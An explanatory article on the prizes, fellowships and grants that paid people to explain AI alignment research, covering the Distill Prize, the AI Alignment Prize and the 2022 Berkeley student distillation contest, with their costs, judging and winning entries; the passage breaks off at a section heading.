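# Prizes, fellowships and grants for explaining AI alignment research

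## What distillation is and why funders began to pay for it

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. Much of it appears in blog posts, technical papers and long exchanges between specialists, and even other specialists often struggle to follow it. Since 2017 a few funders have paid people to explain this research better, through student contests, stipends for writers and grants to individuals. People in the field call this work distillation. A distillation is a clearer explanation or synthesis of existing research, and either the original researcher or someone else can write one. A distiller is someone whose main work is writing distillations.

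LessWrong's *Distillation & Pedagogy* page describes distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand, so a plain summary of one paper qualifies. Jonas Hallgren's *The benefits of distillation in research* (2023) defines it more narrowly as reorganizing existing ideas into a new perspective, which takes more expertise and time. Under either definition, distillation differs from teaching because the writer can't notice a reader's confusion and adjust the explanation, though a written explanation can reach any number of readers.

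Machine-learning researchers also use "distillation" for an unrelated technique, knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one.

Most of the schemes, and most of the writing they produced, appeared on three linked discussion sites. LessWrong is a forum about rationality that now carries a lot of writing on AI. The Alignment Forum is a narrower site for alignment researchers, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and that supplies much of the money for alignment research. Members of all three sites vote on posts and comments. The resulting score, called karma, is a rough measure of how much voters liked a post, not of how many people read it.

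### Research debt

The argument for treating explanation as a job in its own right goes back to *Research Debt* (2017), an essay in the online machine-learning journal Distill. Chris Olah, a machine-learning researcher with a widely read blog, wrote most of it, and Shan Carter illustrated it. The name comes from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. Research debt is the work that every reader must do because research was poorly explained. It takes four forms: poor exposition; ideas that nobody has yet digested into their simplest version; bad abstractions and notation, such as the convention that an object with extra electrons is negative; and noise, or more papers than anyone can filter. Olah and Carter suspected that experts feel the debt mainly as noise.

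Their economic argument concerns what they call interpretive labor, the energy needed to get an idea across. Either the explainer or the reader can do more of this work. Who does it matters little between two people but a lot when there are many readers, because the explainer only has to do it once, while each reader has to do it separately. Olah remarked that an average post on his blog had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second saved about 30 hours in all.

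The same arithmetic applies inside a research community. Suppose that N researchers each write up their own ideas and read everyone else's. If a write-up takes *a* hours to write and *b* hours to read, each person spends *a* + *b*(N − 1) hours. With invented values of *a* = 10 and *b* = 5, that is 55 hours in a group of ten and 205 hours in a group of forty. If everyone instead spends 30 hours on the write-up, and this cuts the reading time to two hours, the totals fall to 48 and 108. The extra care saves each person only seven hours in the small group but nearly halves the total in the large one. Olah and Carter argue that when the burden grows too heavy, researchers protect themselves by specializing, and the field fragments.

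Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an outsider spends 100 hours explaining a difficult paper, and that the explanation helps 200 readers each understand it two hours sooner. The readers save 400 hours, for a net gain to the field of 300. But the writer gives up 100 hours and receives none of the saving, because the readers can read the explanation for free and hardly any of them would have paid for it in advance. A funder could pay the writer, say, $40 an hour. The explanation would then cost $4,000, or $10 for each hour saved. With only 50 readers, the field would break even on hours, and with 20 it would lose 60. Some readers would never have opened the original paper, and counting saved hours leaves out what they learn from the explanation.

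Olah and Carter thought that few people did this work because, for most good researchers, it was not worth diverting energy from new results. They accepted that some researchers have reasons to make their work look difficult, but doubted that this was the main cause, and they did not believe that researchers disliked explaining. People who did want to specialize in explanation had no career path, few places to learn and few role models, and their colleagues did not regard the work as a real research contribution. A blogger who replied that summer in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017) wanted such a career but thought the external rewards were too poor for anyone to do the work except for love of the subject.

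Distill's founders launched the journal to fight research debt in a field that was producing new methods quickly and had no authoritative sources, according to Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025). The journal was a respectable place to publish explanations and had an associated Distill Prize, but Olah and Carter acknowledged that the field still needed reliable jobs for distillers. Distill went on hiatus in July 2021.

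Olah and Carter argued in the essay that refining an idea can take as much effort and understanding as discovering it, so a field cannot hand the task to less skilled non-experts. Much of the funding that followed fits poorly with this claim, since several of the later schemes recruited students and newcomers.

### The call for distillers

The essay concerned machine learning and mathematics in general. John Wentworth's *Call For Distillers*, posted on LessWrong on April 4, 2022, brought its argument into alignment research and collected more than 200 karma. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, began by complaining about the field's writing, including his own. He had recently published a proof that abstractions can be defined equivalently as information that is redundant across a system or as information that stays relevant at a distance. He published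 the proof about two months after he had the rough mathematics, because explaining it was so much work. Even then, he did not think the explanation was very good, and he had still not written one that showed why the result was interesting.

Wentworth proposed two jobs. An independent distiller would study published work and write about it without the researcher's involvement, supplying the motivation, new examples and the central intuition behind an argument. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, though Wentworth had a more technical audience in mind. An adjunct distiller would work directly with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking. This would save the researchers time, and the distiller's examples might speed up the research. His example was Mark Xu, who had written up ideas of the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul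 Christiano, apparently as a step toward doing his own research.

Wentworth said a distiller should be able to invent intuitive examples while reading a mathematical argument, extract its core story, and convey that story in words or drawings. The distiller should also do most of the work of bridging the gap between researcher and reader, so that neither has to put in much effort. An adjunct would need to write quickly and without perfectionism. In practice, even a willing distiller can take up a researcher's time. One person spent about three days writing up a piece of Wentworth's mathematics, although understanding the original took only two or three hours of that. The work also took about two hours of Wentworth's time, and the distiller was still dissatisfied with the result.

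Some commenters objected to the word "distillation" because distilling concentrates a substance, while a good explanation usually dilutes a dense argument with examples, pictures and repetition. Others objected to the division of labor because they doubted that explaining is separate from research. They argued that researchers also have to work through confusion, and that trying to explain a result can reveal that it is wrong.

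Wentworth suggested that would-be distillers seeking money write some sample pieces and show them to one of two funders. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund within the grantmaking organization EA Funds, makes mostly small grants to individuals, many of them for AI safety. It lists its grants in public payout reports and gives written reasons for some of them. It funds much more than explanation. Its *April 2023* (2023) report includes $316,000 for a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors and $200,000 for a forecasting platform. The other funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders, and stopped operating when the exchange collapsed seven months after Wentworth's post.

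Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder in the same circles, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it has directed more than $4 billion to several causes, including AI safety.

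Within three weeks of Wentworth's post, a student group at the University of California, Berkeley announced a distillation contest, and its organizer cited the argument that alignment needed more distillers. Interest in distillation also had other causes. Two weeks before the post appeared, the researchers behind infra-Bayesianism, a difficult theory, had advertised a job for someone to help communicate it. A later LessWrong reviewer thought the field had been ready for a wave of distillations even without the post, but found many of the resulting ones disappointing.

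### Three reasons to pay

People who funded or defended these schemes had different benefits in mind, and the differences affect what counts as success.

The most obvious benefit of distillation is to readers. Rob Miles's website AISafety.info, a large question-and-answer guide also known as Stampy, hired writers for this reason. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* (2023) argued that directing newcomers to the right part of the field took knowledge that was hard to find, and that a single well-written point of access would make it much easier to bring people in. A scheme with this purpose fails if nobody reads the answers, even if they are good.

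Writing an explanation also trains the writer. One researcher who commented on Wentworth's call had spent much of the previous five months on explanatory writing, and suspected that he had learned more from it than any reader would. Another commenter, on a related post, had found that most distillations on the forum, including his own, were good exercise for their writers but of no use to nearly everyone else. A grant that turns a confused newcomer into a competent researcher may be worth the money even if only a dozen people read the resulting post, although a funder would then want to know whether a course or a small research project would have taught that person more.

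Finally, distillations help identify talented people. The organizer of the Berkeley contest wrote in *Calling for Student Submissions* (2022) that it was meant to let students test their fit for alignment work, build social capital for those who might be good at it, and recruit computer science students who had never heard of the subject. Even if most entries were poor, such a contest could succeed by finding a few promising people who would otherwise have gone into other fields.

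These aims can conflict. An EA Forum commenter argued that good distillers need much the same skills as good researchers, and that most people with those skills will choose research because it carries more status. A program that trains and identifies talent well may therefore keep losing its best explainers to research. The commenter thought newcomers could still write decent, directly useful distillations if a senior researcher checked them for errors, which takes far less time than writing them.

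None of these three reasons establishes whether good explanations are scarce for lack of money. In May 2022, the LessWrong writer riceissa responded to Wentworth's call and the Berkeley contest by comparing four ways to get more great explanations: encouraging people, paying them, mentoring them, and studying explanation as a science. Paying works best if many people can already explain well but lack a reason to do it. It can also work if few people can, provided funders can identify them. riceissa believed that almost nobody knows how to produce good explanations reliably and that the skill is hard to learn alone. If so, money and encouragement by themselves would mostly produce mediocre work.

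Wentworth broadly agreed, and conceded that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck. He was more hopeful about picking out the few, because an explanation is public and even a reader with modest expertise can judge it. But he worried that readers may think they have understood when they have not. He proposed having them use the new understanding for something, a much stricter test than a vote or a judge's impression.

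Instead, riceissa wanted research into why some explanations work, and *Exposition as science* (2022) lists ways to do it. One proposal is to break explanations into parts and improve each part. Mathematics textbooks, for instance, mostly illustrate a definition with obvious examples, such as 7 for prime numbers, but students also benefit from surprising examples (2), obvious non-examples (10) and surprising non-examples (91). This research could make every later distiller better, but it produces no explanations of alignment in the meantime, so it fits poorly into a contest or short stipend for writing them.

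### Contests, fellowships and grants

The schemes took three main forms, which differ in when the funder chooses whom to pay and who bears the loss if the work is poor.

A contest invites entries and pays only for those judged best, so the writers carry most of the risk. If a contest with $10,000 in prizes attracts 50 entrants who each work for 20 hours, the funder gets 1,000 hours of work at $10 an hour. If ten entrants win, the other forty are paid nothing. Contests are cheap for the funder and open to people without a track record. They also put off anyone who cannot afford to work unpaid, and they give entrants a reason to do only as much work as they think they need to win. The funder still runs the risk that the judges will reward a fluent explanation that is wrong.

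A fellowship pays selected people a stipend for a fixed period of work. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* (2023) offered fellows $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. The stipend did not depend on how many good answers a fellow wrote, so the funder bore the loss if a fellow was poorly chosen. In return, the organizers could decide what needed explaining, edit drafts as they came in and have the fellows help one another, whereas a contest organizer usually sees only finished entries.

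A grant is money awarded in advance to one applicant for a project the applicant proposed. The funder again bears the cost if the project disappoints, and has less control over it than a fellowship organizer has. The applicant risks only the time spent applying, though the odds of success may be low. The LTFF approved 159 of 825 applications of all kinds, or 19.3 percent, in the eleven months to March 2024 (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). It paid out about $5.4 million in 141 grants in that period, an average of roughly $38,000. A grant funder has to judge from a proposal and some earlier writing whether the applicant will produce a good explanation.

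## Two early prizes that rewarded clear explanation

The two earliest schemes paid for finished work, which funders could read before paying. The founders of the journal Distill launched the Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning in March 2017 to honor people who explain the subject well. The AI Alignment Prize followed in November and paid for research ideas, but in each of its first three rounds the top award went to work that the judges praised partly for how it explained or organized ideas.

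### The Distill Prize

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on March 20, 2017, and the prize launched alongside it with a $125,000 endowment. Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Open Philanthropy funded the prize, which Open Philanthropy also administered. DeepMind (2017) wanted to recognize people who take the time to demystify obscure results.

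According to the prize's page on Distill, each award would be about $10,000, so the endowment could cover roughly twelve. Starting in 2018, a committee would choose winners by the end of each February from work done before January 1. The number of awards would depend on how much outstanding work it found. People could nominate others but not themselves. The work could have appeared anywhere, according to OpenAI's *Distill*. The prize was legally separate from the journal and gave no preference to its articles.

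Open Philanthropy contributed $25,000, a fifth of the endowment, and filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI, though the link to those risks was indirect. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* explains that a culture of fully understanding machine learning systems could make undesirable side effects less likely. The prize would also help the funder meet researchers who think and write clearly about such systems, and who might be more open to thinking about the risks. Clear explanation might eventually make the systems easier to interpret, but Open Philanthropy said this was not a major consideration.

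Open Philanthropy also estimated that, without its money, there was a 60 percent chance the prize would be run just as well, a 30 percent chance it would be run less well, and a 10 percent chance it would not go ahead. By that estimate, the grant would probably make little difference to whether good explainers got paid. The estimate did not apply in the same way to the hope of meeting clear-thinking researchers, because a funder makes such contacts by taking part.

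In August 2018, more than five months after the target date, the editors reported in Distill (2018) that they had not yet awarded that year's prize. They had received 59 submissions, including several lecture series many hours long, and had no good process for evaluating such long material. They also blamed their own perfectionism for the delay. They hoped to make the award by Thanksgiving, but there is no public record of one. The prize's page names no winner, and the journal's home page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still advertises $10,000 prizes beside a notice that the journal is on indefinite hiatus.

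### Why the journal stopped

By August 2018 the journal had published only 12 papers, but it had drawn more than a million visitors, and each paper had been cited 23 times on average. Some articles linked to notebooks in which readers could rerun and change the code behind a diagram. About 6,000 people had opened one, about 3 percent of those who viewed those articles. That share is small, but opening a notebook takes more interest than loading a page.

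The editors announced the 2021 hiatus as a one-year break, but the journal has not resumed. They had founded it in the belief that publishing explanations and interactive articles in a journal would earn authors ordinary academic credit and lead more people to do such work. In Distill (2021), they wrote that they no longer believed this, because institutions open to unusual work took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even in a journal. They had also come to think that the effort each article took, and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required, were bigger obstacles than the lack of somewhere to publish.

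Much of that effort came from the editors, unpaid volunteers with research jobs, several of whom burned out. On early articles they often spent 50 hours or more improving diagrams and prose, about as much work as writing a short article. They had to coach authors and then decide whether to reject their articles. Their advice often came too late, because the author had already settled the foundations of the piece.

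These are the editors' impressions, and they did not measure what held authors back. But they had built the journal on the opposite belief, which makes their change of mind more persuasive. A prize offers money and recognition after the work is done, while Distill's authors needed time and skilled help during it. At $40 an hour, an invented and probably low rate for such editors, the prize's $125,000 would have paid for about 3,100 hours of editing, or 50 hours each for some 60 articles.

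### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, who both wrote on LessWrong, ran the AI Alignment Prize with funding from Paul Christiano. Entrants could submit technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment that they had posted publicly, in blog posts or papers. The organizers tried to give feedback on early entries so that people could improve them.

| Round | Entry period | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Top prize |
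|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 3 to December 31, 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 2 | January 15 to April 1, 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | April 15 to June 30, 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | July 15 to December 31, 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $7,500 (two) |

The organizers had planned to award $5,000 in the first round, but tripled the sum because the entries were better and more numerous than they had hoped. The 17 prizes across the four rounds add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000.

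The judges' comments show that they valued clear explanation, although the prize was not set up to reward it. The first winner was Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. His post *Goodhart Taxonomy* starts from the idea that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real goal once someone optimizes for it, and sorts the ways this can happen. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, praised the post as an excellent write-up and acknowledged that the idea was already widely known. In the second round, the top prize went to a long paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on how learning agents can become misaligned. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) liked its detail, its rigor and how it connected a lot of previous work.

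The clearest case came in round three, when Vanessa Kosoy won $7,500 for *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, a plan for studying alignment with the mathematics of learning. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. Most importantly, they said, it explained why she was working on her chosen problems, concretely enough for others to disagree productively. Kosoy had won $2,000 in each of the first two rounds for more technical work. Clarity may not explain the whole increase, since the third round had few entrants and a larger top prize, and the judges also thought the agenda held promising ideas for research. Kosoy's theory still needed more explanation after this essay, and funders later paid other people to provide it.

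The judges also paid some attention to how readers responded. They commended Alex Zhu, who won $1,000 in the second round, and Alexander Turner, who won $2,500 in the third, for the good discussion their posts started. Discussion is only partial evidence of clarity, since confusing posts can also start long discussions.

### Whether the prize led to new work

Two of the main winners said that the prize had helped get their entries written. Garrabrant's post had been in his drafts for months, about a fifth written, and he thought he would probably not have finished it otherwise. He said finishing it had also got him started on writing publicly. In the comments on *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev's post with the final results, Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably not have written her agenda, or would have written it much later. She was usually reluctant to publish anything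 without substantial theorems, but an essay had seemed suitable for this prize. In hindsight she thought it worth writing anyway.

Both already worked on alignment and had done much of the thinking, so the prize seems to have paid mostly for the writing up, which is close to what Olah and Carter wanted someone to fund. The evidence is thin, though, because it consists of two people's recollections, posted in threads where winners were thanking their funders.

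Other awards look less likely to have changed anything. After the second round, a commenter asked why the prize had rewarded Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper, which was already in progress before the competition, if the aim was to produce work that would not otherwise exist. Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which good alignment work was consistently funded. If he refused to pay for work that would have happened anyway, he argued, the money would stay with him instead of going to a researcher, and every winner would be pushed to claim that the prize had made the difference, which nobody could easily check. His argument makes sense if the goal is to make alignment research a better-paid occupation over many years, but it is weaker for a donor with a small budget who wants particular explanations written soon.

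After the final round, a member of the LessWrong team reviewed the full list of winners and commented that, as far as they could tell, all the winners either worked on alignment full time or had enough financial support to give it their full attention. The commenter had not entered because they had a job and expected a competitive entry to take about a month. Turner objected that he was an exception. He had developed his third-round entry, on limiting an AI system's side effects, in perhaps five to ten hours of spare time a week while researching molecule design and finishing coursework. During the school year he had no research funding and worked as a teaching assistant.

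Turner won without full-time support, though the prize was not his only reason for doing the work. He had also prepared it for an internship application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and extended it as a statistics project. He won again in the fourth round, taking a first prize that CHAI (2019) announced on January 20. By then he was a former CHAI intern.

### Why the prize ended

Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the fourth round because participation had fallen with each round. They had tried to reverse the decline by keeping the fourth round open for five and a half months instead of two and a half, but they received only ten entries. They had also limited each participant to one entry, which may explain some of the drop from the early rounds, but not much of the drop from the third, when only 12 people took part.

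One commenter expected the number of entries to level off on its own, because fewer entries mean better odds for each entrant. The odds did improve, and the prize money per entry rose from less than $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, when four of ten entries won something. Few people entered the last round even so, although nobody could have known in advance how much prize money there would be per entry.

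Turner suspected that some early entrants gave up when they saw how polished the winning work was, and said he had felt this himself in round two. Other readers had concluded that the prizes would go mostly to established people who would have done the work anyway. Slepnev attributed the early number of entries to novelty. He thought that nobody would do good safety research for a mere chance at $5,000, that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries, and that the prize would lose prestige as fewer people entered. He suggested cancelling it, mainly because he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing and had no good ideas for making it grow. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons, but months later commenters were still reminding him and could not find the post.

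### Finished work and new work

The two prizes differed in whom they could reach. Writers could not enter the Distill Prize; someone else had to nominate an explanation they had already published. Such a rule suits people who already have an audience, and it spares them the trouble of applying. It can encourage new explanations only if writers trust that the prize will continue to be awarded, and the Distill Prize never built a record of regular awards.

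The AI Alignment Prize took entries directly from authors, so an unknown person could write something for it. One reader of the first results said the prize had prompted them to put real effort into alignment. They took it as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, and this motivated them rather than the money. But entries did not have to be written for the prize. The third round, which opened in mid-April, accepted anything posted since January 1 that the author had not already entered.

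After the last round, a commenter suggested accepting nominations, as the Distill Prize had done. The Distill Prize received 59 submissions, more than the alignment prize did in any round, though machine learning was also a much larger field. Nominations might have brought in more good work, but they would not have given anyone the time to write it. Another commenter proposed splitting the prize into a conventional award for prestige and a continuous one that would pay for any piece that met a set standard, minus any salary or grants the author had already received for it.

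Another participant, persuaded by Turner's account, concluded that a competition for the best work was the wrong way to bring in new people. They argued that beginners needed gradual rewards more than a single high-stakes result, and that a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring might serve them better.

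## The Berkeley student distillation contest of 2022

The contest that opened at the University of California, Berkeley, in April 2022 suited beginners better than the AI Alignment Prize had. Only students could enter, so nobody had to compete with established researchers, and 17 of the 48 entries won money. Aris Richardson ran the contest for EA UC Berkeley, the university's effective altruism group, with help from Akash Wasil, who chose the suggested readings. It was the group's second contest on AI safety, after one that drew seven entries.

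In *Calling for Student Submissions*, Richardson listed the contest's first aim as recruiting newcomers and its second as engaging students who already had some interest. The last aim was to "potentially" produce useful distillations.

Richardson turned down a self-taught researcher and a recent graduate with a job, because the contest was meant to build up university groups and professionals might intimidate students. Master's and doctoral students could enter, but Richardson didn't advertise this, to avoid putting off undergraduates. EA Berkeley's *AIMS Distillation Contest Interest Form* opened the contest to students in any country, including those who had just graduated or would start university that fall.

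Entrants had to choose a text on alignment that needed a clearer explanation, state which parts they would cover, and explain them with a new example or a new application. They could also propose their own solution to the problem the text addressed. Requiring a new example or application made the contest harder to win by paraphrasing, since a writer who doesn't understand an argument can still reword it but will struggle to invent a case that fits it.

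Wasil's list included Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, which argues that very capable AI could be dangerous, and Evan Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on how a trained system might acquire goals its developers did not intend. It also included several posts by John Wentworth, whose *Call For Distillers* had inspired the contest. Students could pick something else, but the judges might not find it confusing enough to need distilling. Richardson wanted entries written for an audience a few levels below the original's, so a paper for alignment researchers might become a post for computer science students.

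At first Richardson accepted only PDF files. Commenters on LessWrong objected that readers are much less likely to open a linked PDF than to read a post, and that PDFs can't include interactive diagrams. Richardson changed the form to accept links as well. Entrants still did not have to publish anything, which suggests the contest was not meant mainly for readers.

### Turnout and cost

The contest attracted 165 expressions of interest and 48 entries from 26 universities, not counting revisions and accidental duplicates. Richardson awarded $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, six prizes of $500 and nine of $250. The prizes totaled $9,000, or about $188 an entry, compared with $2,000 an entry in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize.

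Richardson estimated spending 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and thought that other people had spent about 70 hours in total on advertising, fundraising and judging. At an illustrative $40 an hour, those 130 to 150 hours would add $5,200 to $6,000 to the prize money, bringing the total cost to roughly $300 an entry.

The value of the prizes depends on how much work the students did that they would not have done anyway. In the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form*, Richardson required entrants to report how many hours they had spent reading and writing because of the contest, excluding any they would have spent without it. He did not include the answers in the published results. The prizes paid for 480 hours of extra study at about $19 an hour if the average was ten hours, or 1,440 hours at about $6 an hour if it was thirty.

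The group advertised hardest at Berkeley, where Richardson hired two students part time to put up flyers, contact clubs and run a table. The table failed, probably because students were preparing for final exams. Flyers did better, and nearly half of the Berkeley entrants, about two people, had found the contest that way. Thirty Berkeley students had expressed interest, but Berkeley produced only five entries.

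The other 43 entries came from universities where the group spent little effort. Most of those students had heard about the contest through digital advertising, a local effective altruism or AI safety group, or a friend. Students who came through a local group probably already knew something about alignment, so they fit the second of Richardson's aims better than the first.

### How the judges scored the entries

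Five people who worked on alignment judged the contest, with two judges reading each entry. They scored it for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality and accessibility. Richardson had also promised to score rigor, but left it out when describing the final rubric. Each judge then gave a rating from 1 to 10, independent of the rubric, and could add any number of "X-factor" points for a merit the rubric didn't cover, such as an unusually good synthesis of several sources. Richardson told the judges that most entries would not deserve any X-factor points.

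Because some judges mark more generously than others, the organizers divided each score by that judge's average score, so a 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25. Nineteen entries scored above average with both of their judges. The organizers ranked these entries' adjusted scores from highest to lowest, added each entry's two ranks, and gave the best prizes to the entries with the lowest totals.

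Here is an invented example with three entries and three judges, whose averages are 40, 30 and 50.

| Entry | First score | Second score | Places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 from Judge 1 (1.25) | 60 from Judge 3 (1.20) | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Q | 46 from Judge 1 (1.15) | 33 from Judge 2 (1.10) | 4 and 5 | 9 |
| R | 48 from Judge 2 (1.60) | 51 from Judge 3 (1.02) | 1 and 6 | 7 |

P wins, even though R has the higher average adjusted score, 1.31 against about 1.23. Adding places ignores how far ahead a score is, which limits how much one enthusiastic judge can help a favorite. That was a sensible precaution when judges could award unlimited extra points. But if those points counted toward a judge's average, they could still hurt other entries. If a judge scored 20 entries, a 40-point bonus for one would raise the average by two points, and an entry that had been one point above average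 would fall to one point below it.

For the division by averages to be fair, every judge must also have received an equally good pile. Suppose that a judge's score equals the entry's quality multiplied by the judge's generosity. The judge's average is then the pile's average quality multiplied by the same generosity. Dividing the score by the average cancels the generosity and leaves the entry's quality divided by the pile's average quality. An entry worth 50 therefore gets 1.25 in a pile that averages 40, but only 1.00 in a pile that averages 50.

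The five judges read about 19 entries apiece, since each of the 48 entries received two readings. If the quality of entries typically differed from the average by 25 percent, and the organizers assigned them at random, the average quality of each judge's set would typically vary by around 6 percent. That difference would matter much more to an entry near the prize cutoff than to an outstanding one. Richardson did not say how the organizers assigned the entries.

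Division works less well if a strict judge takes off a fixed number of points. Suppose two judges have the same opinions, but one always gives 20 points less. If the generous judge gives two entries 60 and 40, dividing by that judge's average turns the scores into 1.20 and 0.80. The strict judge's 40 and 20 become 1.33 and 0.67, so the better entry ranks higher if the strict judge scores it. Having all five judges score a few of the same entries would have shown whether strict judges took off a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion.

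The judges seem to have agreed more than chance would predict. If each judge rated about half of the entries in a pile above average, two judges scoring at random would both favor about 12 of 48 entries, and two who always agreed would both favor 24. The actual number was 19.

The organizers also checked the entries on which their judges had disagreed. One entry had a very high score from one judge and a slightly below-average score from the other, and its combined score was high enough for a prize. The organizers later found an error in their record of the judges' scores, and the entry received $500. They would have had more trouble spotting an error in an entry with two similar scores.

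Richardson also gave three honorable mentions, which brought the total with the 17 prizes to 20. That matches the 19 entries both judges favored plus the disputed one. If these were the same 20 entries, nearly everyone whom both judges rated above average won money, and the ranking mostly determined how much.

### The winning entries

Adam Khoja, a Berkeley student, won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems* (2022), which explains an idea of Wentworth's. A selection theorem is a result about which kinds of agent will do well in an environment that favors some agents over others. Examples of such environments include evolution, a market that bankrupts bad traders, and a laboratory where a researcher keeps some AI designs and scraps the rest. If researchers could prove strong theorems of this kind, they could better predict what sort of AI system a given process would produce.

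Khoja introduces the idea with cleaning robots. Agent A thinks a room is cleanest with a polished floor, but once the floor is polished it prefers it unpolished, so it applies and removes polish forever. It also assumes that whatever its camera sees is the room, so a photograph of another room fools it. Agent B has stable preferences and remembers where it is. A builder who keeps only the robots that work will end up with designs more like B. The robots differ in what Wentworth calls their type signature, meaning an agent's parts, the form they take and how they fit together.

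Khoja then uses the robots to prepare for a real case, the coherence theorems. These assume an environment that favors agents that gain some measurable resource. The agents keep track of possible states of the world, and their actions are bets that use up some of the resource and return an amount that depends on which state occurs. Under these assumptions, the best way to choose among bets is equivalent to maximizing expected utility, and agents that choose differently do worse. Khoja warns that people often apply this result to real agents without checking the assumptions, and says a better theorem would derive the resource's existence instead of assuming it.

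Gabriel Wu of Harvard won second prize for *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, about a 2017 paper by Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. The researchers could make a network label a coffeepot as a macaw by changing each color value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is barely visible. More surprisingly, they found single perturbations that fooled a network on a large share of the images they tried and also worked on several different networks.

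Wu asks the reader to think of a network as dividing the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label. Let *f*(*I*) be the label that the network gives to image *I*, and let Δ be a small change. Wu sorts networks into four categories, from most to least robust:

- For every *I* and every Δ, *f*(*I* + Δ) = *f*(*I*). No small change fools the network.
- For every *I* there is some Δ such that *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*). Each image has its own weak spot.
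- There is some Δ such that, for every *I*, *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*). One change works on everything.
- For every *I* and every Δ, *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*). Any small change at all fools the network.

The formulas for individual and universal perturbations differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is," but they imply different shapes for the borders between regions. Individual perturbations exist if the borders are so wrinkled that most images lie near one. A universal perturbation also requires the borders near real images to line up, so that moving the images in one direction takes them across. Wu calls the formulas rough. The real perturbations did not fool the network on every image, and a change of zero cannot fool it.

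Both winners added something for readers to reason with (the robots and the four categories), which was the purpose of requiring a new example or application. Another entry, *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, stays closer to its source. It presents Ngo's four main premises as pillars supporting the conclusion, with more basic claims nearer the bottom of each, so that readers can work out where they disagree.

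Khoja's post has 41 karma and three comments, according to LessWrong's *Selection Theorems*, compared with 136 karma and 28 comments for the Wentworth post it explains. Apart from the contest results, two later forum items link to Khoja's post: a January 2023 comment on Wentworth's post and a June 2023 post about training AI systems for wisdom. Wu's entry is also still online, but it has no karma score because it is on a personal website.

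### Errors that judges might miss

When Richardson announced the contest, a commenter worried that students could easily write distillations that looked good but contained subtle misunderstandings only someone in the field would notice. Richardson replied that there was a list of 15 possible judges, sorted by how much they knew about alignment, and that at least one person with a full-time job in alignment would almost certainly read the entries. In the end, all five judges worked in the field.

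However, they had little time for each entry. Other people gave 70 hours to the contest, some of which went to advertising and fundraising. Even if all 70 had gone to judging, each reading would have averaged less than 45 minutes. That is enough time to judge whether an explanation is clear, but not always enough to check it against a difficult original.

The winning entry had a flaw of this kind. Khoja wrote that Agent A went wrong because its goal depended on the current state of the room, while Agent B's did not. A commenter on the post pointed out that B's goal probably depends on the state of the room too. The difference is that B, unlike A, assigns a number to each state and tries to raise it. Another reader defended Khoja's wording on the grounds that B compares the room with a fixed goal, while A compares it with a goal that changes along with the room. The first commenter still thought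 the examples conveyed the right intuition, and called the post probably the best-written entry they had seen so far. Khoja offered to make corrections after the contest.

The mistake did little harm. Readers caught it because Khoja had posted the entry on a forum where people who knew the subject could reply, whereas an entry submitted only as a PDF would have had two readers.

Another commenter wanted Richardson to pay every student whose work met a set standard, so that entrants would face less uncertainty. The commenter thought anyone with about 40 hours of reading in AI safety could judge an entry's understanding and rigor reasonably well, and perhaps two in 100 small prizes would go to work that later looked poor. Richardson could not see how to define a standard for writing without pushing everyone toward the same kind of piece. The proposal also depends on quick readers noticing errors,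 and even the specialist judges gave first prize to an entry with a technical slip.

### Whether the contest found new people

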